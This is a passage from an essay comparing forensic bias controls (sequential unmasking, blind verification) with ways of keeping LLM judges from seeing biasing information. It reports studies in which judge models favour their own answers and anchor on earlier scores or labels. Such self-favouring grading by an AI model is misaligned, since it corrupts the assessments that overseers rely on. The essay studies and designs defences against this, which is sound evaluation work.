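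A language model may not work the same way, but the evidence for instructions is no better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) didn't tell eight judges which model had written each medical answer, and instructed them not to infer it. The judges still favoured their own answers. The study had no comparison group without the instruction, so we can't tell whether it helped a little, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. Warnings to disregard earlier scores have failed too.

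A stronger method is to have a model rewrite the prompt. Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar at Meta proposed this in 2023 as System 2 Attention. The model first rewrites the prompt without opinions and irrelevant material, then answers from that version alone. This helped with factual questions accompanied by a misleading opinion and with arithmetic problems containing an irrelevant sentence. Those tests didn't involve grading, but the method would suit a grading prompt with the launch date in the middle of a paragraph.

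The rewriting model can introduce bias because it reads everything. If it sees that an earlier reviewer gave the summary a 9, it could tone down the one sentence in the article that contradicts the summary. A human case manager who knows about a confession poses a similar risk when choosing what to pass on.

Rewriting can also change the meaning by accident. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) asked a model to change the style of computer programs without changing what the programs did. They discarded about 2% of the rewritten programs because these gave different outputs on the test cases. No equivalent test exists for a rewritten news article. A safer method is to have the model only mark passages for removal, and have an ordinary program delete them and check that every other word is unchanged.

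Many grading records keep the author, the earlier score and the article in separate fields. A program can then delete a field without reading it, so nothing in the field can bias the program. A developer can even withhold an AI agent's own words from its overseer.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports an experiment in which ten judges scored sets of 20 story ideas that models had picked from a shared list. The prompt attributed each set either to the judge itself or to "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Sets averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when attributed to the judge and 4.5 when attributed to another model, regardless of which model had chosen them, and all ten judges favored sets labeled as their own. The two prompts differ only in the label, so deleting it removes the whole gap.

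Deleting names made much less difference in the medical experiment. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the author of every answer to 200 questions, the judges favoured their own answers slightly less than when the names were hidden. This may be because the story labels explicitly identified the work as the judge's own, while a model may not recognise its own product name. A model may also avoid favouring its own answers when its name is visible. Deleting names is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and rules out one influence, but developers shouldn't expect it to fix self-preference.

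The strongest method is to start a new call for each verdict, so that nothing carries over from an earlier exchange, and to copy in only the fields on an approved list. An approved list is safer than a list of forbidden fields because the program will by default leave out any field an engineer adds later, such as "customer complaints".

Grading in a new call to a language model keeps information from the judge more completely than any laboratory can keep it from a colleague. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, a guide to working with automated fingerprint searches, describes how an examiner handing over a case may remark that the identification is easy or that the investigating officer needs a name as soon as possible. A new call involves no such conversation. This argument is based on how the models work, and it holds only if the judge has no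 other source of information. Some services add notes from earlier conversations to the prompt, and a judge that can search the company's files may find an earlier score.

### One record through the filter

Suppose the company's database holds this invented record, and the program copies only the task, the article and the summary:

| Field | Content | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Score the summary from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the article. | Copies it |
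| Article | The city council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Marsh Street bridge for repairs until October. | Copies it |
| Summary | Second draft, after a score of 9: On 3 March the council voted 7–2 to close the Marsh Street bridge until October. Repairs will cost $4 million. | Flags the opening words |
| Publication date | 4 March 2026 | Releases it on request |
| Author | Our newest model | Withholds it |
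| Earlier score | 9 | Withholds it |
| Editor's summary | The Marsh Street bridge will shut for seven months. | Withholds it |
| Launch note | A score below 6 delays the launch. | Withholds it |
| File name | newest-model-draft-2.txt | Replaces it with a random number |

The earlier score appears twice, once in its own field and once inside the summary. Deleting the field would miss the second copy, so the program searches the text it is about to send for model names and for words such as "score" and "draft". It finds a match and asks a person to look. The person decides that the opening words are a note about the draft, not part of the summary, and removes them. This remains:

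> Score the summary from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the article.
>
> Article: The city council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Marsh Street bridge for repairs until October.
>
> Summary: On 3 March the council voted 7–2 to close the Marsh Street bridge until October. Repairs will cost $4 million.

The judge can confirm that the article doesn't mention the cost, but it needs the article's publication date to check "3 March". The prompt should let it request a missing fact instead of guessing. The program logs the request, finds the publication date on its list of items it may release, and starts a new call that includes it. "3 March" was right, so only the statement about the cost is unsupported.

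The company keeps the original record, the exact text of both calls, the names of the withheld fields, the edit to the summary and the judge's request so that it can repeat the grading or investigate a complaint. It has to store them where the judge can't open them. The developer can also use this log to improve the filter. If the judge asks for the publication date in many cases, the developer should send it every time, because otherwise the company would be comparing scores based on different information.

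### What the graded work gives away

The filter can't remove the summary itself, just as a case manager can't remove the words from a handwriting sample. How much those words affect experts is uncertain. NIST, the US standards institute, noted in a report on handwriting examination that the field had little research on bias, some of which used trainees or members of the public.

The main worry with language models has been self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own work more favourably than it deserves. Having the model grade its answer in a new call doesn't rule this out, because whatever shaped the answer's style is still in the model's weights.

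Ansari and colleagues measured how much of the preference remains when the names are hidden. Eight models each answered 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. For each answer, the measure is

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own judge

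If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the result is 2. Every judge ranks the same answer, so a model can't raise the result simply by writing well.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers, from all eight judges | Self-preference, in places | How often it ranked its own answer above a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
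| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The average was 1.22 places. It was 1.26 places without a scoring rubric, and between 0.53 and 0.62 in simulated consultations with patients, depending on the length of the conversation. The last column would be misleading on its own, because the other judges also usually ranked Opus first, while the two Qwen models moved their own answers up but still left them near the bottom.

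Careless ranking can't explain this pattern, because Opus and Terra wrote the two best sets of answers and still moved their own up. A judge that makes many random errors pushes answers towards the middle of the list, which would have moved these two models' answers down.

It is less clear that the judges recognised their own work, or that their rankings were wrong. A model that favours detailed answers will also write them, so it can rank its own work highly without recognising it. Longer answers did rank higher, by about 1.3 places for each doubling in length. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with those of physicians, so a judge that disagreed with the other seven may sometimes have been right.

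Questions with checkable answers avoid this problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether computer programs would pass tests, and then ran the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass a failing program when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. That ratio probably exaggerates the bias, because GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time and the ratio therefore compares small error rates. A strong model also tends to fail on hard problems, where mistakes are difficult to spot in anyone's program. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty. But when the judges instead checked whether simple written instructions had been followed, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a margin of error that included no bias.

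*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* makes the strongest case that self-preference is mostly an illusion. A judge that answered a question wrongly may miss the error in its own answer, but it may be just as likely to miss one in another model's answer. Where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, the experimenters replaced the judge's answer with an inferior one from a third model and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. Only 10.4% of the self-preference in earlier experiments remained. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9%, but it favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own 54.1%, still 20 points more than it gave the replacements.

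That test covered older and mostly smaller models, and the larger ones tended to keep more of their bias. It also measured something different from the medical rankings, where judges moved up even answers that the others considered excellent. Together, the results suggest that recent judges favor their own work, but that the raw rate at which a judge picks its own wrong answers greatly overstates this bias.

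The story experiment suggests that judges' preference for their own answers depends heavily on wording. The models had only picked sentences from a list, so the judges saw no prose of their own. Each model still had characteristic choices, which let a simple classifier identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. But without labels, the judges gave their own selections almost no advantage (0.003 points on the seven-point scale) after adjusting for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge. That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. Including them raises the advantage to 0.18 points.

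### Disguising the author

If style gives the author away, a developer could try to disguise it. Mahbub and Feng tested this with multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason, and then acted as a judge between its own answer and a rival's. Before the judging, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. These are the results for four of the nine judges:

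| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong | Recognised its own answer when asked | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% | −0.26% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% | +2.34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% | +2.33% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% | +0.05% |

Replacing two words in an answer with synonyms made every judge in the table better at rejecting its own mistakes. Lower answer quality doesn't explain the improvement, because human raters saw no difference in quality and judges with no answer of their own in the comparison were affected much less.

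Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to reduced self-recognition, but this explanation fits the table poorly, because Mistral Small improved the most despite almost never recognising its own answers to begin with. A judge might favour familiar wording even when it can't identify the author.

Disguising a judge's own answer also makes the judge less likely to choose that answer when it is right. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, with an average gain of about 0.8%. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest loss, 2.8%, although it was one of the judges most inclined to defend its own mistakes. Mahbub and Feng disguised only the judge's answer, so they don't show what would happen if a program disguised both answers, as it would have to if it didn't know which answer was the judge's.

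Disguising the answers more thoroughly made self-preference worse. When the judge paraphrased the rival's answer into its own style, it recognised its own answer more often and more strongly favoured its own wrong answers. Without a difference in style, it apparently chose the answer it agreed with. No disguise can remove that preference without changing what the answer says. When judges were tested on the same kind of questions with the control from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, self-preference disappeared for two of the three, so much of the apparent self-preference may have come from ordinary mistakes about the passage.

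Synonyms are a poor choice for the company with the news summaries, because replacing "most" with "many" can turn a false statement into a true one, and the judge needs to notice such differences. A laboratory would reassign a case if the examiner had a personal connection to it. Similarly, the company can use a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote the summary. It should avoid the whole model family, since judges in the medical experiment ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Pombal and colleagues also found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Changing developers does not guarantee that the judge is independent, because many models learn from similar data or from each other's outputs.

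## Releasing information in stages

Some biasing information is necessary for the task, such as the suspect's print for a fingerprint examiner or the reference answer for an AI judge. The laboratory or developer can still choose when the examiner or judge sees it.

Timing matters because a reference can change how someone reads the evidence, as Mayfield's print changed Green's reading of the one from Madrid. Udo, van der Kemp and de Poot (2026), in *Decision-making at the crime scene*, note that expectations influence perception most when what people see is weak, noisy or ambiguous, which describes many crime-scene prints. Examiners who write down what they see in a blurred print before seeing a reference at least have an independent reading to compare with later ones.

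### Sequential unmasking

Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, set out such a procedure for DNA:

1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone, recording which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed to it and how likely it is that the test missed something.
2. The analyst writes down which variants would include a person as a possible contributor and which would exclude one.
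3. If someone's DNA was bound to be there, such as the victim's in a sexual assault, the analyst now sees that person's profile, works out what the other contributor must have, and records the criteria again.
4. The laboratory calculates how common people who meet those criteria are in the population.
5. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile and check it against the recorded criteria.

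Suppose a sample from two people shows variants 12, 14 and 15 at one location in the DNA, plus a faint signal at 16 that may be noise. Each person has at most two variants there. The victim has 12 and 14, so the other person has 15. A suspect with 15 and 16 fits perfectly if the signal at 16 is real, but badly if it is noise. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile therefore has a reason to call the signal real. An analyst who follows the five steps has to decide whether it is real before seeing that profile.

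Laboratories already interpret samples this way when they have no suspect and search a database for a match, so the procedure is feasible. Its benefit is less certain. In a commentary, the biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed with the principle but objected that nobody knew how common such bias was in DNA analysis, and that laboratories adopting the procedure wouldn't know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues replied with a list of studies showing bias in other kinds of examination. Brent Ostrum, another commentator, read those studies and found that several had tested only students. The two he found most intriguing had tested five and six fingerprint experts, and the shifts in their conclusions were mostly away from identifications.

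### Limits on changing the first reading

The 2008 procedure lets analysts change their first interpretation as much as they like, provided they record the changes. Dror and colleagues thought this too permissive when they proposed linear sequential unmasking (LSU) in 2015, because a record makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They didn't want to forbid changes either, since the reference can alert an examiner to a real oversight. They suggested several possible limits:

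- The laboratory caps the number of changes, for example as a share of the original marks.
- Examiners may add to their first analysis but not delete from it.
- Examiners rate their confidence in each part of the analysis before they see the reference. They may revise a low-confidence judgment fairly freely, but a change to a high-confidence one needs a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory forbids it altogether.

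Confidence ratings can also show early that a print is hard to read. If an examiner is unsure about most of it, several examiners can read it independently and agree on what it shows before any of them sees the suspect's print.

A ban on deletions would have stopped Green from altering his original marks, but not from adding new features that he could find only with Mayfield's print beside him. A cap on all changes would have limited both kinds of change.

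Under LSU, the examiner eventually sees the reference, but the procedure controls when that happens and what the examiner may do afterwards. Blinding instead keeps information from the examiner permanently. LSU is therefore a poor choice for a confession or a model's name, which nobody ever needs to reveal.

According to Dror, the FBI Laboratory paid more attention to working in this linear order partly because of the findings on circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. Some fingerprint specialists prefer to go back and forth between the two prints.

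### Which item comes first

LSU was designed for comparing a trace with a reference. LSU-Expanded extends the idea to any set of documents and orders them by the three ratings on the worksheet from Quigley-McBride and colleagues. The examiner starts with the material that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

The rule is easy to follow when one item has the best score on all three ratings, but often none does. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in an invented abuse case. The file held a video of the police interview with the child, a word-for-word transcript of it, and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript first, then watch the video, and read the suspect's statement last. Sixteen would watch the video before reading the transcript, and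 would also leave the suspect's statement until last.

Otgaar and colleagues favour the video because it is the original evidence. Those who wanted to delay it worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. Both groups can appeal to LSU-Expanded, because the video may be both the most objective and the most biasing item, and the rule doesn't specify which rating takes priority. The disagreement is mostly about the two records of the interview, since nearly everyone left the suspect's statement until after at least one of them.

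### What fingerprint examiners change

The best evidence on revisions comes from a study by the FBI and the research company Noblis. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, gave each of 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints. The software showed the crime-scene print alone and had the examiner mark its features, then displayed the reference print and recorded every later change. These are the results for the 2,957 comparisons that examiners completed:

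| Examiner's conclusion | Did the prints share a source? | Comparisons | Share with features added or deleted | Features added, relative to the first marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Yes | 1,695 | 90.3% | 21.1% |
| Identification | No | 1 | 100% | 76.5% |
| Inconclusive | Yes | 554 | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Inconclusive | No | 150 | 23.3% | 5.1% |
| Exclusion | Yes | 130 | 40.8% | 8.5% |
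| Exclusion | No | 427 | 28.1% | 4.6% |

The reference clearly affected how examiners read the other print. Even when they reached no conclusion, they added nearly three times as many features when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers. That isn't necessarily bias, because examiners can use a true match to find real but faint details. A panel that reviewed a sample of the changes found most reasonable, but it also found occasional features that nobody could have detected without the reference.

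Ulery and colleagues conclude that large changes to an examiner's marks are not a reliable sign of error. The one false identification seems to support LSU, because any of the proposed limits would have stopped or flagged at least some of the examiner's changes. The examiner had marked 17 features, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13. The examiner rated the comparison "easy", but of the ten other examiners who saw the same pair, eight excluded a match and two were undecided. However, this examiner kept none of the original marks in 16 of 22 comparisons, and only one of those 16 was a false identification.

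The study also shows a drawback of strict limits. Examiners at first judged some prints good enough only to exclude a person, but later made 103 correct identifications from them. A rule that held examiners to their first judgment would have lost all 103, about 6% of the correct identifications, and would not have prevented the single false one. Such a rule might prevent more errors in casework, but the study included only 578 comparisons of different fingers, too few to estimate how many.

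Limits based on confidence have a different problem. The examiners coloured each area of the print by clarity, and the clearest colours meant they were certain which features were present and where. Yet they changed features in those areas in 72% of identifications. If a laboratory sent every such change for blind review, it would review most of its identifications. The median clarity rating from several examiners predicted changes slightly better than the examiner's own rating, which suggests that people's certainty is an imperfect guide to what they will later revise.

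Marking the evidence in detail may itself change examiners' conclusions. On 83 pairs that also appeared in an earlier study without detailed marking, examiners identified 24% of the prints they had first judged useful only for ruling out a match, compared with 3% in the earlier study. Those identifications were correct, but a procedure that makes examiners more willing to declare a match could also produce false ones.

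Because the software imposed the same order on everyone, the study can't show whether that order reduces errors. No published trial appears to have given working examiners the same cases with and without LSU and counted their mistakes, so Wells's objection still stands.

### When the later information wins

Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, did vary the order in which people saw information. They recruited 252 people, mostly through an association of medical examiners, and showed them four deaths, each from a single gunshot. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs. They also saw a written history and scene photographs, which pointed to either suicide or homicide. The researchers randomly assigned both the version of this context and whether it came before or after the autopsy photographs. Participants gave a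 verdict after each stage and could not change the first one later.

The context overrode the autopsy photographs in both orders. With the suicide context, participants gave 153 final verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide. With the homicide context, they gave 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide.

Dror and colleagues report that decisions changed at a rate of 45.4% when the context came second and 16.3% when it came first. They calculated these rates from each group's totals before and after the second stage, so the rates are closer to a verdict shift than a flip rate, and the share of people who changed their minds may be higher.

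Counting the final verdicts separately for each order gives an uncomfortable result for sequential unmasking:

| Order | Context | Final verdicts | Agreed with the context | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopsy first | Suicide | 138 | 68% | 17% |
| Context first | Suicide | 132 | 45% | 33% |
| Autopsy first | Homicide | 124 | 80% | 9% |
| Context first | Homicide | 140 | 59% | 32% |

Participants who examined the autopsy photographs first, as LSU recommends, agreed with the context in 74% of their final verdicts. Those who saw the context first agreed with it in 52%, and more of them were undecided at the end. Participants seem to have given more weight to the information they saw last. However, nearly half of the possible final verdicts are missing, and the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups.

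Agreeing with the context wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a photograph of one wound often can't show who fired the gun, while a report that police officers shot the woman can. Freeman and Strömmer made a similar point about deaths in custody. The participants also didn't have to justify a new verdict and faced no limit on changes, so the experiment tested the order of information without the restrictions that distinguish LSU from the 2008 procedure.

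Even so, the first verdicts are useful. In one of the four cases, among people who had seen only the autopsy photographs, 22 chose homicide and two chose suicide. After the same group received the suicide context, three chose homicide and 28 chose suicide. A court that received only the final verdicts might think the autopsy supported suicide, but a court that received both sets could see that the conclusion came from the circumstances.

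### Locked notes for AI judges

The closest experiment on AI judges is by Tapwal and colleagues, who had five small models compare pairs of summaries. In the ordinary procedure, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the text to support each one. It then had to treat the notes as final, score each summary from them alone, and add up the scores.

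Most tests compared two paraphrases by the same model, so neither summary should have won. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The judges first gave a verdict after seeing false labels that attributed each summary to an LLM or to older software. They then learned the true labels and could change their verdict.

| Judge | Ordinary verdicts changed | Verdicts from locked notes changed | Ties with locked notes and false labels |
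|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 22% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 5% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 8% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 18% | 88% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 15% | 90% |

Asking the judges to consider the four criteria without locking any notes made almost no difference. They still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts.

The gap between the first two columns is very large, but it probably doesn't measure what it seems to. The ordinary judges' choices under different labels show why. This table gives the share of 1,000 pairs in which each judge preferred summary 1:

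| Judge | No labels | True labels | False labels | Uninformative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Mistral always chose summary 1, both with the false labels and when it saw the true labels from the start. Correcting the labels should therefore not have changed its verdicts, but it changed 76% of them. Zephyr shows the same pattern. These judges may have treated the correction as a hint that their answer was wrong, regardless of what the labels were. Asking again without changing the labels would have tested this, but Tapwal and colleagues report no such control.

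A preference for the first summary also explains some of the high scores for label anchoring. The scoring method counts a move towards summary 1 as following the label when the labels are true and resisting it when they are false. All five ordinary judges therefore got the maximum anchoring score with true labels and about zero with false ones. Judges are unlikely to follow only true labels, so the presence of any label probably made most of them favour summary 1. Position alone can't explain this preference, because the judges split their choices almost evenly when there were no labels. Swapping the true labels for false ones moved Gemma by 20 points, Llama by 10 and the other three not at all, although Mistral and Zephyr were already at 100% and had no room to show an effect.

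Locked notes did remove the lean towards summary 1. In every label condition, the two summaries' win counts differed by no more than eight in 1,000, mainly because the judges declared ties, which was correct for these pairs. But a judge that always declared a tie would look even steadier, and Tapwal and colleagues don't show that judges with locked notes can still pick out a clearly better summary.

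They also report no confidence intervals. With 1,000 pairs per judge, random error in these percentages should be only a few points. A bigger limitation is that the experiment covered one kind of task and five models with seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

The biggest difference from LSU is that the printed prompt shows the labels next to the summaries while the judge writes its notes, whereas LSU would withhold the labels until the notes were finished. The experiment therefore tests only whether writing evidence down before scoring helps, so it can't show whether withholding information does. The labels were also irrelevant, so a developer could have deleted them. Staging is meant for material like a reference answer, which this experiment didn't include.

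### What word-by-word processing implies

The position of a reference in the prompt matters because most language models process text from left to right, so what they compute for each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. If the answer comes before the reference, the reference can't affect how the model processes the answer. But the verdict comes after both, so the reference can still influence it.

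For the same reason, telling the model to score the answer before it consults the reference is a weak safeguard if the reference is already in the prompt. The first score is certain to be independent of the reference only if the model writes that score before the reference enters the context window.

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that these models can't avoid order effects. They prove that, for any such model, some input can be reordered in a way that changes the probability of some output. The result is modest because it doesn't give the size or direction of the effect, and because one of its assumptions is that the output depends on the position of the text, which is already most of the conclusion.

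Their experiments are more informative, though they used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and involved estimating numbers instead of grading. An irrelevant number in the prompt shifted the models' estimates towards it, with anchoring rates between 38% and 51% for the six models they list. In a test with 289 people, the irrelevant number influenced estimates more when it came before the background information than when it came after. In the gunshot study, later information had more influence, but that information was relevant. A developer therefore can't assume that either the first or the last item will have more influence, and has to test the judge with both orders.

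Averaging over all orders takes few calls when the prompt contains few items. Three items, such as a question, an answer and a reference, can appear in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Ten items have over 3.6 million, so the developer would have to sample. According to Wu and colleagues, the typical error from averaging k random orders is at most 0.5/√k, so 2,500 calls bring it down to one percentage point or less. Averaging removes only the effect of the order, and the reference still influences the verdict in every call.

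Staging creates its own order effect, because the judge's first score is still in the conversation when it reconsiders. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar effect in people, in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and then tended to stick to it. So if a judge keeps its score after seeing the reference, the score may have been sound, or the judge may only be sticking to its first answer.

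### A staged protocol for a judge with a reference answer

Suppose the company wants a judge to mark its model's answers to mathematics questions against reference solutions. Reference solutions tend to help when a question has a single correct answer.

One question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model answers 400, reasoning that only numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 qualify, which is four in every ten. The reference solution also reaches 400, but it starts with 1,000, subtracts the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5, then adds back the 100 multiples of 10, which it has subtracted twice.

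The protocol has four steps:

1. The judge sees the question, the answer and two criteria, but not the reference. For each criterion it gives a verdict, a reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and the program saves them.
2. The program adds the reference to the conversation.
3. The judge may propose changes, and must say which part of the reference led to each one.
4. The program accepts changes to verdicts with a confidence of 3 or less. It sends any other change to a second grader, which sees neither the reference nor the first verdict.

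This is how the (invented) record might look:

| | Is the final number right? | Is the explanation valid? |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict | No | Yes |
| Confidence | 2 | 5 |
| Reason | Removing 500 even numbers and 200 multiples of 5 leaves 300 | The last digit settles whether 2 or 5 divides a number |
| Proposed verdict after the reference | Yes | No |
| Reason for the change | The first count removed the multiples of 10 twice | The answer doesn't use the reference's method |
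| Program's response | Accepts the change | Sends it to the second grader, which finds the explanation valid |
| Final verdict | Yes | Yes |

The reference helped the judge find a mistake in its own count. It also pushed the judge toward rejecting a valid explanation for using a different method, which is the solution fixation that Li and colleagues observed. Banning all changes to the judgment would have preserved the counting mistake, while allowing any change would have let the judge wrongly reject the explanation.

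The confidence rule works in this example because the judge is unsure about the verdict it got wrong. Real judges may be confident and mistaken. Before relying on the rule, the company should run the first step on answers with known marks and check that verdicts rated 4 or 5 are right more often than the others. If they aren't, the program can't use the ratings to decide which changes to question. The company should also count how often the reference changes a verdict, in which direction, and how often the change is correct. If most changes to confident verdicts are correct, the limit is too strict.

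### Separate calls instead of stages

LSU spreads the examination over time because an examiner who has seen the suspect's print can't unsee it. A developer can instead call the judge twice, once with the answer alone and once with the answer and the reference. Neither call sees the other's verdict, so the second can't anchor on the first and there are no notes to lock. The developer can accept the verdicts if they agree and have a person look at the reasons if they differ. Over many answers, the rate of disagreement, adjusted for chance variation, also measures how much the reference influences the judge.

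The developer can split the task further. For the counting question, one call could extract only the answer's final number. A program could then check whether that number equals the reference's 400, and another call could assess the explanation without seeing the reference. This resembles the DNA procedure, in which the analyst records an interpretation and then compares it with the suspect's profile. It is stricter, though, because nothing that has seen the reference can reinterpret the answer. The split works only when the items being compared are short. A judge that compares an essay with a reference essay has to read both, so the risk of circular reasoning returns.

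Staging within one conversation does have the advantage that the judge can say what the reference made it notice, such as that it had removed the multiples of 10 twice. With two separate calls, someone else has to work out why the verdicts differ. The judge's explanation may not give the real cause of the change, but it can point a reviewer to an error to check.

No published experiment seems to have compared the two approaches on judges that use reference answers. Separate calls are still the better default because their independence comes from what each context window contains and doesn't rely on the model following an instruction to leave its earlier notes alone. The basic version of each approach takes two calls per answer, so they cost about the same.

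## Checking a verdict without showing the first one

The second grader in the staged protocol performs a blind verification, meaning it doesn't see the first verdict. *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), a statement of research needs from OSAC, which develops US forensic standards, contrasts this with open verification, in which the second examiner knows the first decision and may also have the notes. The verifiers in the Mayfield case knew the first examiner's decision.

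### Blind and open verification

*A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) describes how the US Army's crime laboratory blindly verified every fingerprint comparison in its casework for six months. The second examiner received only the crime-scene print and the reference prints that the first examiner had compared with it. The laboratory withheld the first examiner's marks and conclusion, as well as whether a reference print came from a database search or belonged to the victim. The second examiner could ask for relevant facts, such as the surface the print was on. The two examiners then compared conclusions and resolved any differences.

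Verifying every conclusion is more thorough, and it also helps hide the first examiner's decision from the verifier. If a laboratory verifies only identifications, a verifier who receives a case can guess that the first examiner made one.

The best evidence that verifiers follow a first verdict they can see comes from firearms casework. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* reports that second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of the proposed conclusions when they worked blind and 12.5% when they didn't. According to Scientific American, a prominent firearms examiner testified in 2023 that in over 50 years he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first.

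The gap between 42.3% and 12.5% suggests that many open verifiers accept conclusions they would not have reached alone. It doesn't show that the blind verifiers were right, because nobody knows the true answer in real cases. The disagreements were about how strong the evidence was, so many may have been small.

Blinding can also fail at the last step, when a junior examiner who reached an independent conclusion may give it up in the discussion. In the same study, a higher-status examiner's proposed conclusion had about 2.5 times the odds of becoming the final one. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, the firearms section manager reviews and documents both conclusions before the examiners discuss them.

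Quigley-McBride and colleagues write that verifiers who know a colleague's opinion are naturally biased to agree with it. Langenburg and colleagues found a more complicated effect when they gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six comparisons. Sixteen saw conclusions attributed to an internationally recognised expert, 12 saw conclusions attributed to an ordinary trained examiner, and 15 saw none. Seeing a conclusion made the specialists more reluctant to declare a match. Those who saw one made four errors, compared with 46 among medical students. There were twice as many students as specialists, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Professionals who know they are in an experiment may also be more careful than they are in ordinary work.

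OSAC recommends blind verification for fingerprints in several circumstances, but says that no complete, well-designed and published study has examined its costs and benefits. Laboratories therefore have good evidence that blind verifiers disagree more often, but little evidence about how much more accurate the final conclusions are.

### An earlier score in the prompt

AI pipelines can use open verification by accident. When a model revises an answer and a judge grades it again, the program may copy a record into the judge's prompt that still contains the earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the new score.

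The experimenters had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but not exceptional texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counted as acceptance. The prompt had three versions. The first had no information about earlier grading, the second said that the text was a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. Each judge graded each text 100 times per version at each of four temperature settings. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

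The table compares the prompt that included an earlier score with the one that had no information about earlier grading:

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
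| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

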